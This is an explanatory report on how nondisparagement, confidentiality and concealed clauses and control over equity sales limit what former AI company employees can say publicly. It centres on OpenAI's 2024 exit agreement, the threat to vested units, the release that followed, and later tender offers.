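# Nondisparagement Clauses, Confidentiality Terms and Equity Leverage as Limits on Insider Evidence About AI Companies

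## How an employer can limit what a former employee says

Employers limit what former employees say about them mainly by contract. A person who leaves a job may have promised to keep the company's secrets, not to criticise it, or not to reveal that such a promise exists. At companies that develop advanced AI, these promises matter for public oversight, because former staff are among the few people who can tell outsiders whether a company keeps the safety commitments it announces.

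A company may promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities, delay the release if the tests go badly, and publish a report. Outsiders can read the report, but they cannot see the tests the company left out of it or the argument over the release date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most of what the public learns about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, whether they volunteer it, follow an industry norm or obey a legal requirement. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but had only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society.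 They added that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

Governments have long relied on insiders in other industries. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They call whistleblower programmes a promising way to uncover breaches of AI rules and expect them to work better if they offer money, protection and anonymity. Their sample includes only people who spoke, so it cannot show how many others kept quiet or why.

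The public knows about such contracts at AI companies largely through a few disputes. Two involve OpenAI, one over its exit agreement and its control of share sales, and the other over a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about its agreements. The others concern Anthropic's severance terms and a lifetime ban on criticism at Google DeepMind. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) covers the ban.

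### The promises

A *confidentiality clause*, often called a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), is a promise not to reveal a company's non-public information. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, cites an estimate that nearly ninety per cent of US firms use NDAs, which cover more than half of the workforce. Under American common law, an employer and an employee can agree to make almost any kind of information confidential, although courts expect the restriction to serve a legitimate business interest. Trade secret law binds even employees who signed nothing, but it protects only proprietary information that the company keeps confidential and that is not generally known. A former employee could do real harm by publishing a model's code or an unrepaired security flaw, and the signers of the 2024 letter accepted that trade secrets deserve protection.

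A *nondisparagement clause* is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover statements that are true or already public. Defamation law applies to everybody without a contract, but it requires a false statement of fact, so truth is a complete defence and opinions do not count. The law firm Mintz (2015) advises writing nondisparagement clauses "generously to encompass facts and opinions", and many courts have accepted that a true statement can breach one. National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses* describes a Georgia case in which former employees signed a settlement that forbade "disparaging or defamatory remarks", then told others, accurately, that their old employer was under investigation for insurance fraud and other crimes. The state's Court of Appeals upheld a judgment against them. Many of these clauses have no end date, according to the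 insurance publisher IRMI's entry *nondisparagement clause*.

A nondisparagement clause may bind only the departing employee, or it may be *mutual*, with the company and the employee each promising not to criticise the other. Employers tend to resist mutual clauses because a company with thousands of staff could be liable for a rude remark by someone who had never heard of the agreement. According to the National Law Review, many employers would rather drop the clause than make it mutual, and those that do agree can limit their side to a few named managers. Lawyers from Mintz, whose advice Legal Dive reports, recommend that a contract set out the employer's duties separately from the employee's, since unclear wording can lead to disputes over who promised what.

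A *concealed clause* is one whose existence the signer has also promised not to reveal. The wording can be short. McLaren Macomb, an American hospital, offered staff it was permanently furloughing a severance agreement in which the employee "acknowledges that the terms of this Agreement are confidential", according to the text reproduced by JD Supra. Employees could disclose the terms only to a spouse, to legal or tax advisers, or when legally compelled. The agreement also contained a confidentiality clause and a nondisparagement clause, both of which applied "at all times hereafter". In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together, ruled that the hospital had broken labour law just by offering these terms to non-supervisory staff. The board objected partly because the secrecy term stopped people from discussing the agreement with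 former colleagues who might receive a similar one. People who leave under a concealed clause therefore don't hear how others negotiated or whether anyone refused.

A *non-interference clause* is a promise not to disrupt the company's dealings with its customers, suppliers, investors or staff. It is usually meant to stop departing salespeople from taking clients with them. If loosely worded, it might also cover an engineer who warns a customer about a product.

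A *general release* is a document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, guidance from the EEOC, the US agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination, includes a sample that describes the release as "a complete and final settlement" of the employee's claims up to the date of the agreement. A release on its own does not restrict speech, but it still affects what outsiders learn, because court cases are one way internal documents become public. The name can also mislead, since the same document may contain a nondisparagement clause and a promise to keep the whole agreement secret.

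### When people sign, and what they get for it

A contractual promise is usually binding only if the other side gives something in exchange. Lawyers call this *consideration*, and the EEOC defines it as something of value "to which a person is not already entitled". A lump sum on top of everything the employee is owed therefore counts, but payment for holiday already earned does not.

This explains why the promises tend to be made at different times. New employees normally sign the confidentiality clause when they are hired, in return for the job, and accept the rules governing any shares around the same time. The general release comes when the job ends. Senior executives often negotiate severance terms when they join, according to the EEOC, but other employees typically first see a severance agreement when the employer ends their job. The company offers, say, three months' pay in return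 for a release, often with a nondisparagement clause attached.

An employee who resigns, by contrast, may be offered no severance pay and so have no reason to sign anything new. A company that wants this person's signature must either offer something else in return or have written the duty to sign into an earlier document, such as the terms of a share award. Whether the second method works depends on whether the original award made the shares conditional on signing, which is not obvious. If the employee already owned the shares outright, letting the employee keep them is not consideration.

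Under US law, an employee must also sign a waiver of discrimination claims knowingly and voluntarily. Most courts look at how clear the document was, how much time the employee had to read it, whether a lawyer was involved and whether the employer paid more than it already owed. Financial need matters little. In one case in the EEOC's guidance, a woman who had signed in exchange for ten weeks' pay argued that the offer was an ultimatum, because she was raising her grandchildren and the household lived on her wages. The court did not accept that money trouble and the loss of a job amounted to duress.

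### One employee, three statements

Suppose that Mara, an engineer, tested models for safety at an AI company and has now left. She wants to say three things in public:

(a) The company's latest safety report came out two months after the date it had promised.

(b) A test that the company never published found that the model could help a novice with a dangerous task.

(c) The company's leaders are careless about safety.

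| | (a) Late report | (b) Unpublished test | (c) Careless leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause | Allowed | Barred | Allowed, if she reveals nothing internal in support |
| Nondisparagement clause | Barred | Barred, since the result discredits the company | Barred |
| Concealed clause | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Non-interference clause | Risky if she says it to a customer or investor | Risky in the same setting | Risky in the same setting |
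| General release | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Each row covers one clause by itself. Statement (a) is true and can be checked against dates the company itself published, so it is neither secret nor defamatory. A broad nondisparagement clause still covers it, because it "detracts or discredits", which is how some courts have understood "disparaging". The clause also covers (c), which is an opinion. Mara therefore could not make either statement, although a journalist who knows less than she does could publish both.

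Now suppose the company releases her from the nondisparagement clause but keeps the confidentiality clause in place. She may say (a) and (c) but still not (b), which is probably her best evidence for (c). If a reader asks why she thinks the leaders are careless, she can give only a vague answer.

The concealed clause bars Mara from saying that she has promised not to make the three statements, though it does not bar the statements themselves. If a reporter calls, she cannot explain why she has no comment. If she had bargained for a mutual clause, the company would at least have to avoid disparaging her as well.

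A contract generally cannot stop a former employee from making a *protected disclosure*, which is a report, usually to a government body, that the law also shields from retaliation. Under EEOC guidance, for example, an employee who has signed a full release may still file a discrimination charge with the agency without first returning the severance pay. This protection covers only what a particular statute names, and a late safety report or careless management may not break any law.

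### Whether the clauses change what people say

Evidence suggests that nondisparagement clauses deter criticism even though companies rarely go to court over them. *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, examines how reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers, changed after California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct. According to the summary in the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), which counts nondisparagement agreements as NDAs, the average employer rating fell by about 6 per cent, with the drop concentrated among firms that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. Reviewers wrote about 8 per cent more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros", and they hid less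 about who they were. Negative information increased more in industries where NDAs are more common, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to the #MeToo movement that prompted the laws.

The press seems to have benefited too. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found that after such laws, the affected firms received more news coverage than comparable firms and the articles became more negative. Coverage increased mainly at firms with many employees and high media visibility.

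Both studies concern misconduct at ordinary employers. Neither measures what an AI researcher would say about a test result, and the laws they examine freed people to talk about illegal acts, whereas (a) and (c) are not illegal acts. The studies do support the conclusion that some people who stay silent under these contracts have something unfavourable to report.

### Shares that an employee owns and cannot spend

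If a former employee breaks a nondisparagement clause and the company sues, it may struggle to prove how much the remark cost it. The National Law Review warns employers about this problem and suggests either fixing the damages in advance or seeking a court order to stop the disparagement. The company has more leverage over a former employee who holds its shares.

Young technology companies pay their staff partly in shares, or in units that work much like shares. Employees earn them in instalments, commonly over four years, a process called *vesting*. People who leave early lose the unvested part, which is normal. *Vested equity* is the part the employee has already earned. *Clawback* means taking back or cancelling pay or equity after the employee has earned it.

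Equity can easily become worth more than salary. Suppose Mara earned $300,000 a year and, on joining, received shares worth $1.2 million that vested over four years. On paper, this doubled her pay. If the share price has risen fivefold when she leaves after four years, she holds $6 million in shares and has earned $1.2 million in salary. Real figures can be larger. When Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though holdings differ between the earliest employees and the newest.

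Mara cannot pay rent with her $6 million in shares while the company is private. No exchange lists the shares, and private companies commonly restrict transfers, so she may be unable to sell even if she finds a willing buyer. She may also owe tax before she has sold anything.

In a *tender offer*, a company organises a window in which holders may sell their shares at a set price, either to outside investors or to the company itself. Such offers are the main way staff turn equity into cash before a listing, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, although some employees also arrange private sales. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion.

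A stock market listing reduces the company's leverage gradually. Anthropic (2026) announced that its shares would start trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) noted that the company's filing set later dates for the resale of more of its restricted stock. Before a listing, the company that organises the tender offer can also decide who takes part. It might cancel Mara's shares, or let her keep them but never let her sell, which it can do by leaving her off the list of participants. Either threat puts $6 million at stake, compared with $75,000 for three months' severance.

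## OpenAI's exit agreement and the threat to vested equity

OpenAI's equity documents required employees to sign a release. When employees resigned, the company gave them a much broader contract and warned that they could lose their vested equity if they did not sign it. The news site Vox made this public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). Five days later Vox published the key documents, so anyone can compare their wording with what OpenAI's executives said about them.

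### What the equity papers required

OpenAI gave its staff *profit participation units* rather than ordinary shares. These are a form of equity that entitles the holder to part of the company's future profits. Business Insider reported that an employee's pay included a base salary of $300,000 and about $500,000 a year in these units, so most of it was equity.

The units were interests in Aestas Management Company, a holding company that was a member of Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (10 April 2023) contains the rules on vesting and leaving. Grants vested over the usual four years, with a quarter vesting on the first anniversary and the rest in monthly instalments.

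Section 7.5 contains the unusual rule. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims against the Company and the other Members", covering events up to the day they left. If they missed the deadline, the company reduced their units to zero, including the vested ones, and they had to return any distributions they no longer had a right to. If someone died, the rule applied to their estate, which also had 60 days to sign.

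An employee who read this clause on joining would have learned that leaving meant giving up legal claims, but the clause did not mention criticism of the company.

### What OpenAI asked people to sign

The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned began with a letter confirming their last day of work. The letter told anyone with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Besides releasing claims, the agreement, titled "General Release", contained most of the other promises that an employer can ask of a departing employee.

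Under section 1, the only thing the employee received for signing was that she "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". OpenAI offered no severance pay. In section 6 she gave up almost every legal claim against OpenAI, including claims over unpaid bonuses, discrimination and whistleblowing, while OpenAI gave up no claims against her.

Under the nondisparagement clause in section 14, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI or a long list of people connected with it, including its officers, directors, employees and equity holders. The clause had no end date, but it covered only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A lawyer could argue that a researcher who warns the public about a safety problem has a different aim, but few people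 would want to risk their savings on that argument.

In the same section the employee promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with current or prospective staff, suppliers, vendors or investors. Someone who advised a friend against taking a job at OpenAI might have broken that promise.

Section 10 required the employee to keep the agreement's terms "completely confidential" for ever. She could share them only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and she was liable if a family member passed them on. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Section 10 covers the "terms and monetary settlement amount" and does not mention the agreement's existence. But a former employee who told a reporter she had promised not to criticise OpenAI would have disclosed one of the terms, so in practice there was little difference.

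Former employees could lose their units by refusing to sign, and signing did not remove that risk. Under section 11, if OpenAI established that a former employee had broken the agreement, it could recover everything she had received under it, including equity, along with its legal fees. She could therefore lose her units over an interview she gave years after signing.

The document still allowed the employee to file charges with any state or federal agency and give it information, to disclose sexual harassment, and to take part in collective action that labour law protects. However, she agreed not to take any money an agency won on her behalf. Under these terms Mara, the safety tester in the earlier example, could have taken her unpublished test result to a federal agency, but she could not have told a journalist that the company's safety report came out late. OpenAI's agreements later became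 the subject of a complaint to the SEC.

### The seven-day deadline

Under the equity papers, departing employees had 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to review them, an OpenAI representative replied by email that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". A second employee asked for two more weeks. The representative answered that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and added that this was true for everyone and the company was "just doing things by the book".

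Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer and one of four legal experts Vox consulted, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". In sections 7 and 9 of the agreement, the employee acknowledged that OpenAI had advised her to consult a lawyer, that she had done so or chosen not to, and that she was signing "without any duress or undue influence". But a person with a week to read a long contract, and millions of dollars depending on it, might have signed those statements without a real chance to find a lawyer. One former employee who signed what he called "the secret general release" mentions more recent legal advice about it in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about which former employees had signed the agreement.

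The seven-day deadline raised a separate legal problem for employees aged 40 or over. Federal law gives them at least 21 days to consider a waiver of age-discrimination claims, which section 6 included in the release. Insisting on seven days would probably have made that waiver invalid, although the rest of the release could have survived.

Two cases are too few to show how often OpenAI imposed the shorter deadline. Vox, which had seen hundreds of pages of documents, described a wider pattern of pressure in which most people gave in. When one man refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers that replaced the threat to cancel his units with a threat to exclude him from future share sales.

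### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

The secrecy term barred anyone who signed the agreement from describing it, and employees who had not yet resigned were unlikely to have seen it. The people best placed to reveal the terms were those who had seen the document and refused to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo had posted that he left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans). He later confirmed publicly that he had given up his equity so that he could leave without signing the exit agreement. Piper gave no figure for his equity, but wrote that it would probably have turned out to be "a huge sum of money", and elsewhere that a departing employee's vested equity was likely to be worth millions. At the $500,000 a year that Business Insider reported, two years of vesting comes to about $1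 million before any growth, although Kokotajlo's own package may have been different. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion in May 2024 to $300 billion by April 2025.

Kokotajlo may not actually have lost the units. After Piper's article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Futurism pointed out that this seemed to contradict Kokotajlo. Both accounts could be true if his 60 days had not run out, or if OpenAI had the right to cancel his units but had not used it. Under section 7.5, cancellation was the default for anyone who did not sign, so the company's statement implies that it had not been applying its own rule. Kokotajlo could not have known that when he refused, because the documents he had been given provided for cancellation. His refusal is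 therefore evidence about his motives, since he expected to lose a great deal of money in exchange for the freedom to speak.

Another former employee did sign. In a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, this person said they had left about a year earlier and signed a nondisparagement agreement "for no other reason" than to avoid losing equity. The terms also required them to keep quiet about the agreement itself.

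Piper's article came out when outsiders were already asking why so few former staff would talk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike had resigned that week. Together they led the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under control. Leike's first message was only "I resigned", but some days later he wrote that he was worried OpenAI had moved away from a safety-focused culture. Piper had by then seen the exit agreement. When she asked OpenAI's spokesperson whether the promise not to cancel equity was a change of policy, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Her sources close to the company told her that it was a change from the policy as they had understood it.

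### What the executives knew

On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology in which he acknowledged "a provision about potential equity cancellation" in the exit documents. He repeated that OpenAI had never used it and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that his team had caught it about a month earlier and that the delay in catching it was "on me".

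The signatures make these accounts harder to accept. Altman signed the Aestas papers as chief executive on 10 April 2023, and according to Vox all three signatures on the page were his. Kwon, as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed the letter giving people 60 days to sign or lose their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the general release.

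The case for believing Altman is that he could have signed the Aestas agreement without knowing what people had to sign when they left. The agreement is long and technical, the release rule comes about fifty pages in, and chief executives routinely sign such papers on their lawyers' advice. Even a careful reader would have seen a demand for "a general release of claims", which is a normal thing to ask for, and would not have guessed that staff would later receive a lifetime ban on criticism under that name.

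Altman's apology was mainly about the threat to equity, which is in the document he signed in 2023. Business Insider set his denial beside his signature for that reason. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the papers without his knowledge and received no direct answer, only an apology from Kwon for the distress the company had caused. The general release offered departing staff only units that had already vested, so an executive who knew that they routinely promised never to criticise the company had reason to wonder why they agreed. The documents do not show whether Altman knew about this promise.

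Kwon's position is weaker. The letter is short, and the sentence about keeping vested units is in plain English. He may have signed a template that other staff filled in, but he was the company's senior lawyer, and it was his job to know what its standard exit letter meant. Vox quoted one of the seven-day replies from that same spring, so OpenAI was still pressing people to sign around the time his team noticed the problem, and possibly afterwards.

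In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to consider a brief supporting co-founder Elon Musk's claim, in his lawsuit against Altman and the company, that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration in which he wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how far he was involved in them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov concluded from this that Altman was probably lying about other important things, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, in which it promised to put safety and the public benefit first.

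Markov worked for Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His evidence is mostly about what Altman told staff. Futurism reported that he learned of the clause in 2024 and that his account covers a company-wide meeting about the controversy, while The Decoder connected his accusation to the documents that surfaced after Altman's denial. None of these reports says Markov saw Altman read or approve the terms, so on whether Altman knew of them, he seems to have relied largely on the same signatures as everyone else. (Futurism also wrote that staff signed the clause early in their time at OpenAI, but the papers show that they signed it on leaving, having earlier accepted a duty to sign a release.) OpenAI did not comment directly on his allegations about Altman.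 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief, partly because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her, so the declaration never faced cross-examination.

Altman did face questioning a year later, when Musk's case went to trial. Fortune (2026) reported that he disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling Musk's lawyer: "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This answer is about his character in general and does not show who had read the equity papers. The verdict does not show this either, because Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, an advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had brought them too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the case.

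The documents show that Altman signed a provision allowing vested units to be cancelled, but not that he read it. This threat to take back earned pay remained in OpenAI's papers for about five years, and no senior executive has admitted to noticing it before 2024.

### Whether the clause would have held up

No public ruling has settled whether OpenAI could have enforced the nondisparagement clause. The agreement made such a ruling unlikely because Section 20 sent disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco under California law.

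The main argument against the clause is that OpenAI gave no consideration for it. If Mara's units had vested, they were already hers, so she got nothing in return for promising silence, and a court should not enforce that promise.

OpenAI could answer that the former employee never owned the units outright, because she had accepted them under rules that cancelled them unless she signed a release within 60 days of leaving. The agreement therefore looks like a real exchange, since signing got her $6 million she would not otherwise have had.

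But the rules asked for much less than OpenAI demanded. Section 7.5 called for a release of claims about past events, while promises of non-disparagement, secrecy and non-interference restrict future conduct. Mara could have met the condition and kept her units by delivering a plain release of claims, so OpenAI gave nothing for the additional promises. Section 7.1, also in the Aestas agreement, supports this reading. It required a document "in form and substance reasonably satisfactory to the Company" when members wanted to transfer their interests. The release rule has no such phrase, although the drafters clearly knew how to give the company control over a document's contents. In 2024, some readers of the papers suggested that departing employees should have their own lawyers write a simple release, then sign it and send it in.

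Vox reported, however, that other passages of the equity papers gave the company wide discretion, including a power to reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed. Signing the long agreement gave a person little security against those powers, because section 11 let OpenAI take the units back for a breach, though the company might argue that signing still gave some.

The position is different for someone who had already signed, because courts generally hold adults to their contracts without asking whether the bargain was a good one. Mara might argue that OpenAI misled her, because its letter described the document as the release that her equity papers required. But in section 16 she had agreed that she was not relying on any statement outside the agreement. She might also argue duress. Courts give financial need little weight, but OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that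 people had already earned, which is stronger pressure than withholding severance. The McLaren Macomb ruling gives non-supervisory staff a further argument, but OpenAI's agreement exempted rights that labour law does not allow employees to waive, and criticism of a model's safety may have little to do with working conditions.

Even a clause that would probably fail can keep people quiet. Suppose a lawyer tells Mara that there is an 80 per cent chance an arbitrator would throw it out. If she speaks and OpenAI pursues her, she has a one-in-five chance of losing $6 million, an expected loss of $1.2 million. She must also pay half the cost of the arbitration, plus OpenAI's legal fees if she loses, and her only gain is the value of having spoken. Even if she won, she might still be bound by the rest of the agreement, because section 18 kept the other terms in force if one was invalid.

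### The release of May 2024

In his apology of 18 May, Altman promised that OpenAI would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign. He did not release those who had already signed, but invited any who were worried to contact him. On 22 May OpenAI promised in a statement to Vox never to take away vested equity and to remove nondisparagement clauses from its "standard departure paperwork". It said it was releasing former employees from existing nondisparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

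The next day, OpenAI wrote to former staff that, whether or not they had signed the agreement, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also notified its current staff of the change.

The table compares what the equity papers demanded with what the exit agreement added, and shows what the announcement changed.

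| Term in the exit agreement | Did section 7.5 of the Aestas agreement require it? | After May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up legal claims | Yes | Unchanged |
| Nondisparagement | No | Released, unless mutual |
| Secrecy about the agreement's terms | No | The statement to Vox does not mention it |
| Non-interference with staff, suppliers and investors | No | The statement to Vox does not mention it |
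| Confidentiality of company information | No, although separate agreements did | Unchanged |
| Loss of vested units | Yes, for anyone who did not sign | OpenAI promised never to do it |

According to other press reports, the message to former staff was slightly broader than the public statement, because in it OpenAI also promised not to enforce agreements against recruiting its employees. That would cover part of the non-interference clause, but a former employee who wanted to warn an investor would still have had reason to check whether section 14 prohibited it.

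The exception for mutual clauses applied to people who had negotiated their own terms, not to those who had signed the standard form, in which only the employee promised not to disparage. The people it covered were probably more senior than most, since companies seldom make this promise to junior employees, and senior people tend to know more. OpenAI could argue that each side had given its promise in return for the other's, but that does not explain why it could not release the former employees from their promises and still keep its own. The public could not tell who was in this group, because the negotiated agreements may also have included secrecy terms.

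Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Several people publicly confirmed receiving the message. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* notes that Beth Barnes, who leads research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that OpenAI had recently released her. Sceptics suggested at the time that OpenAI might have left out its best-informed critics, who would still have been barred from revealing this. In a later online discussion, one participant said they knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the message, apart from people with mutual clauses. This makes a selective release less likely, but outsiders could not completely rule it out because anyone left out might still have been bound to secrecy.

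The release may not bind OpenAI as firmly as a new contract would. Section 19 of the exit agreement allowed amendments only in a document signed by both parties, and OpenAI's message was a one-sided notice. Former employees gave nothing in return for it. Later management, or a buyer of the company, might argue that the old promises still applied and that the notice only described OpenAI's intentions in 2024.

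Section 19 restricts amendments, but it also refers to waivers, and a company usually doesn't need the other side's signature to waive a right that exists for its own benefit. The missing consideration may not matter under California law, which governs the agreement, because section 1541 of the state's Civil Code provides that a written release ends an obligation with or without new consideration. Courts also apply *estoppel*, which can stop a party from going back on a promise after somebody has reasonably relied on it. If Mara had criticised the company because it told her in writing that she was free to, OpenAI would have had great difficulty punishing her for it.

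The legal effect depends largely on the exact words each person received. If OpenAI wrote that it *released* someone, the nondisparagement obligation is gone, but if it wrote only that it *would not enforce* the clause, the obligation arguably still exists, and the company might try to withdraw its assurance for future statements, though not for past ones. The public statement used the word "releasing", while press accounts of the individual messages spoke of not enforcing. Section 19 also provides that waiving one term does not waive any other, so a person could be free to criticise OpenAI and still have a duty to keep the agreement's terms secret, although that duty protected very little after Vox had put the terms online. Former staff who wanted certainty could have asked OpenAI to sign a short amendment.

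Many former employees seem to have trusted the release, or at least thought the risk acceptable. Eleven months after it, twelve of them signed a court filing that accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. One of the twelve, Markov, had much of his savings in OpenAI equity and worried that a victory for Musk would reduce the value of his units. Former employees who needed to sell their units had another reason for caution, because the promise not to cancel units did not guarantee that holders could sell them.

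## OpenAI's control over who could sell shares

In May 2024 OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, but while it remained private it could still decide who was allowed to sell them.

### The second letter

OpenAI had already used this power against the former employee who hired a lawyer. In its second set of papers, OpenAI told him he would be ineligible for future tender events unless he signed. He would still own the units, and they might keep rising in value, but he would probably have to wait for a stock market listing to sell them, and OpenAI had not promised one.

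The threat to exclude people from tender offers was harder to fight in law than the threat to cancel vested units, because OpenAI had no duty to find anyone a buyer. A chance to join a tender offer could therefore count as consideration for a promise of silence, which would have made the promise easier to defend. Federal rules that require a listed company to open its tender offer to every holder of a class of shares do not generally apply to private companies.

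A former employee could argue that OpenAI had paid her mostly in units, that both sides expected regular sales, and that a company must use its discretion under a contract in good faith. American courts recognise this duty but apply it narrowly when the contract gives the discretion in plain words. OpenAI's equity papers gave it in plain words, and the discretion that Vox described included blocking former employees from selling.

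The papers also allowed OpenAI to buy back a holder's units at "fair market value", whether or not the holder wanted to sell. The holder would be paid but could still lose out. No public market sets the price of a private company's units, so somebody has to estimate it, and the company knows far more about its prospects than a former employee does. The company also chooses the date. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in February 2024 to $157 billion that October. A holder bought out in February, even at an honest price, would have missed a gain of about 80 per cent, or slightly less per unit because new investors had bought in.

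A forced buyback is still a weaker threat than exclusion from sales, because once OpenAI has paid a critic in full, she has no units left to worry about. A critic who keeps her units but cannot sell them has a reason to stay on good terms with the company for years.

### Sales before June 2024

OpenAI had already let some staff cash out through at least one earlier tender offer, Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. In late 2023 the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading a new offer that valued the company at about $86 billion. That offer was in its final stages when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November. Three former employees who had planned to sell told Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, that they now expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower valuation.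 Altman returned within days, and by February 2024 the offer again valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Trusted Insight (2024).

Former staff could sell shares, but on worse terms than current staff. They had later selling windows and lower caps, and OpenAI could exclude those who worked for competitors. Goldman (2024) wrote in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* that the earlier offers had drawn criticism for making it harder for former employees to participate and for penalising those who had joined a competitor.

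OpenAI had an ordinary business reason for such rules. Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, a commentary by a company that deals in private shares, argues that the important question about these sales is whom they are designed to retain. A company that holds a sale to retain staff gains little by including former employees, and even less by including those who now work for a competitor. The rules also applied regardless of what a person had said in public. The second letter is better evidence of an attempt to silence people, because it made access to sales depend on signing a document with a nondisparagement clause.

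The competitor rule could still fall heavily on people with safety concerns. A researcher who tests advanced models has few possible employers outside the companies that build them. If she distrusted OpenAI's safety work and left for a competitor she trusted more, she risked losing access to the share sales.

### The change of June 2024

In June 2024, a few weeks after Vox published the exit papers, OpenAI told employees that it had changed its policy. According to a CNBC report that Goldman quotes, current and former staff would now "participate equally in its annual tender offers" with the same limit, and people working for competitors could take part. OpenAI also said it would not force anyone to sell units back. Current staff would still come first if holders wanted to sell more than the buyers would take.

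This went further than the May release because it dealt with the threat in the second letter. But it was a policy change, and a company can reverse a policy more easily than a contract. Unless OpenAI also amended the clauses that gave it discretion, later managers could return to the old rules before any new round.

### The rounds since then

The first large test came in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share. (Press reports usually call OpenAI's units shares or stock.) According to Goldman, about 400 current and former employees who had received their units more than two years earlier could take part. Each could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI guaranteed current employees the whole amount but former employees only $2 million.

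The preference could have mattered, because holders had $2 billion of eligible stock and SoftBank would buy only $1.6 billion. If everyone had tried to sell as much as possible, former employees would have had to absorb the entire $400 million shortfall. No one's limit could be cut by more than $8 million, so at least 50 former employees would have been unable to sell their full amount. A former employee with $2 million or less to sell could still have sold all of it.

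OpenAI seems to have dropped the competitor rule. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic, appeared to meet the conditions for selling any OpenAI shares they owned. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees were taking part.

In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Reaped $6.6 Billion in Pre-IPO Stock Sale* reports that OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million because of strong investor demand, and that about 75 people sold the maximum. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the total, while the others averaged a little over $8 million each.

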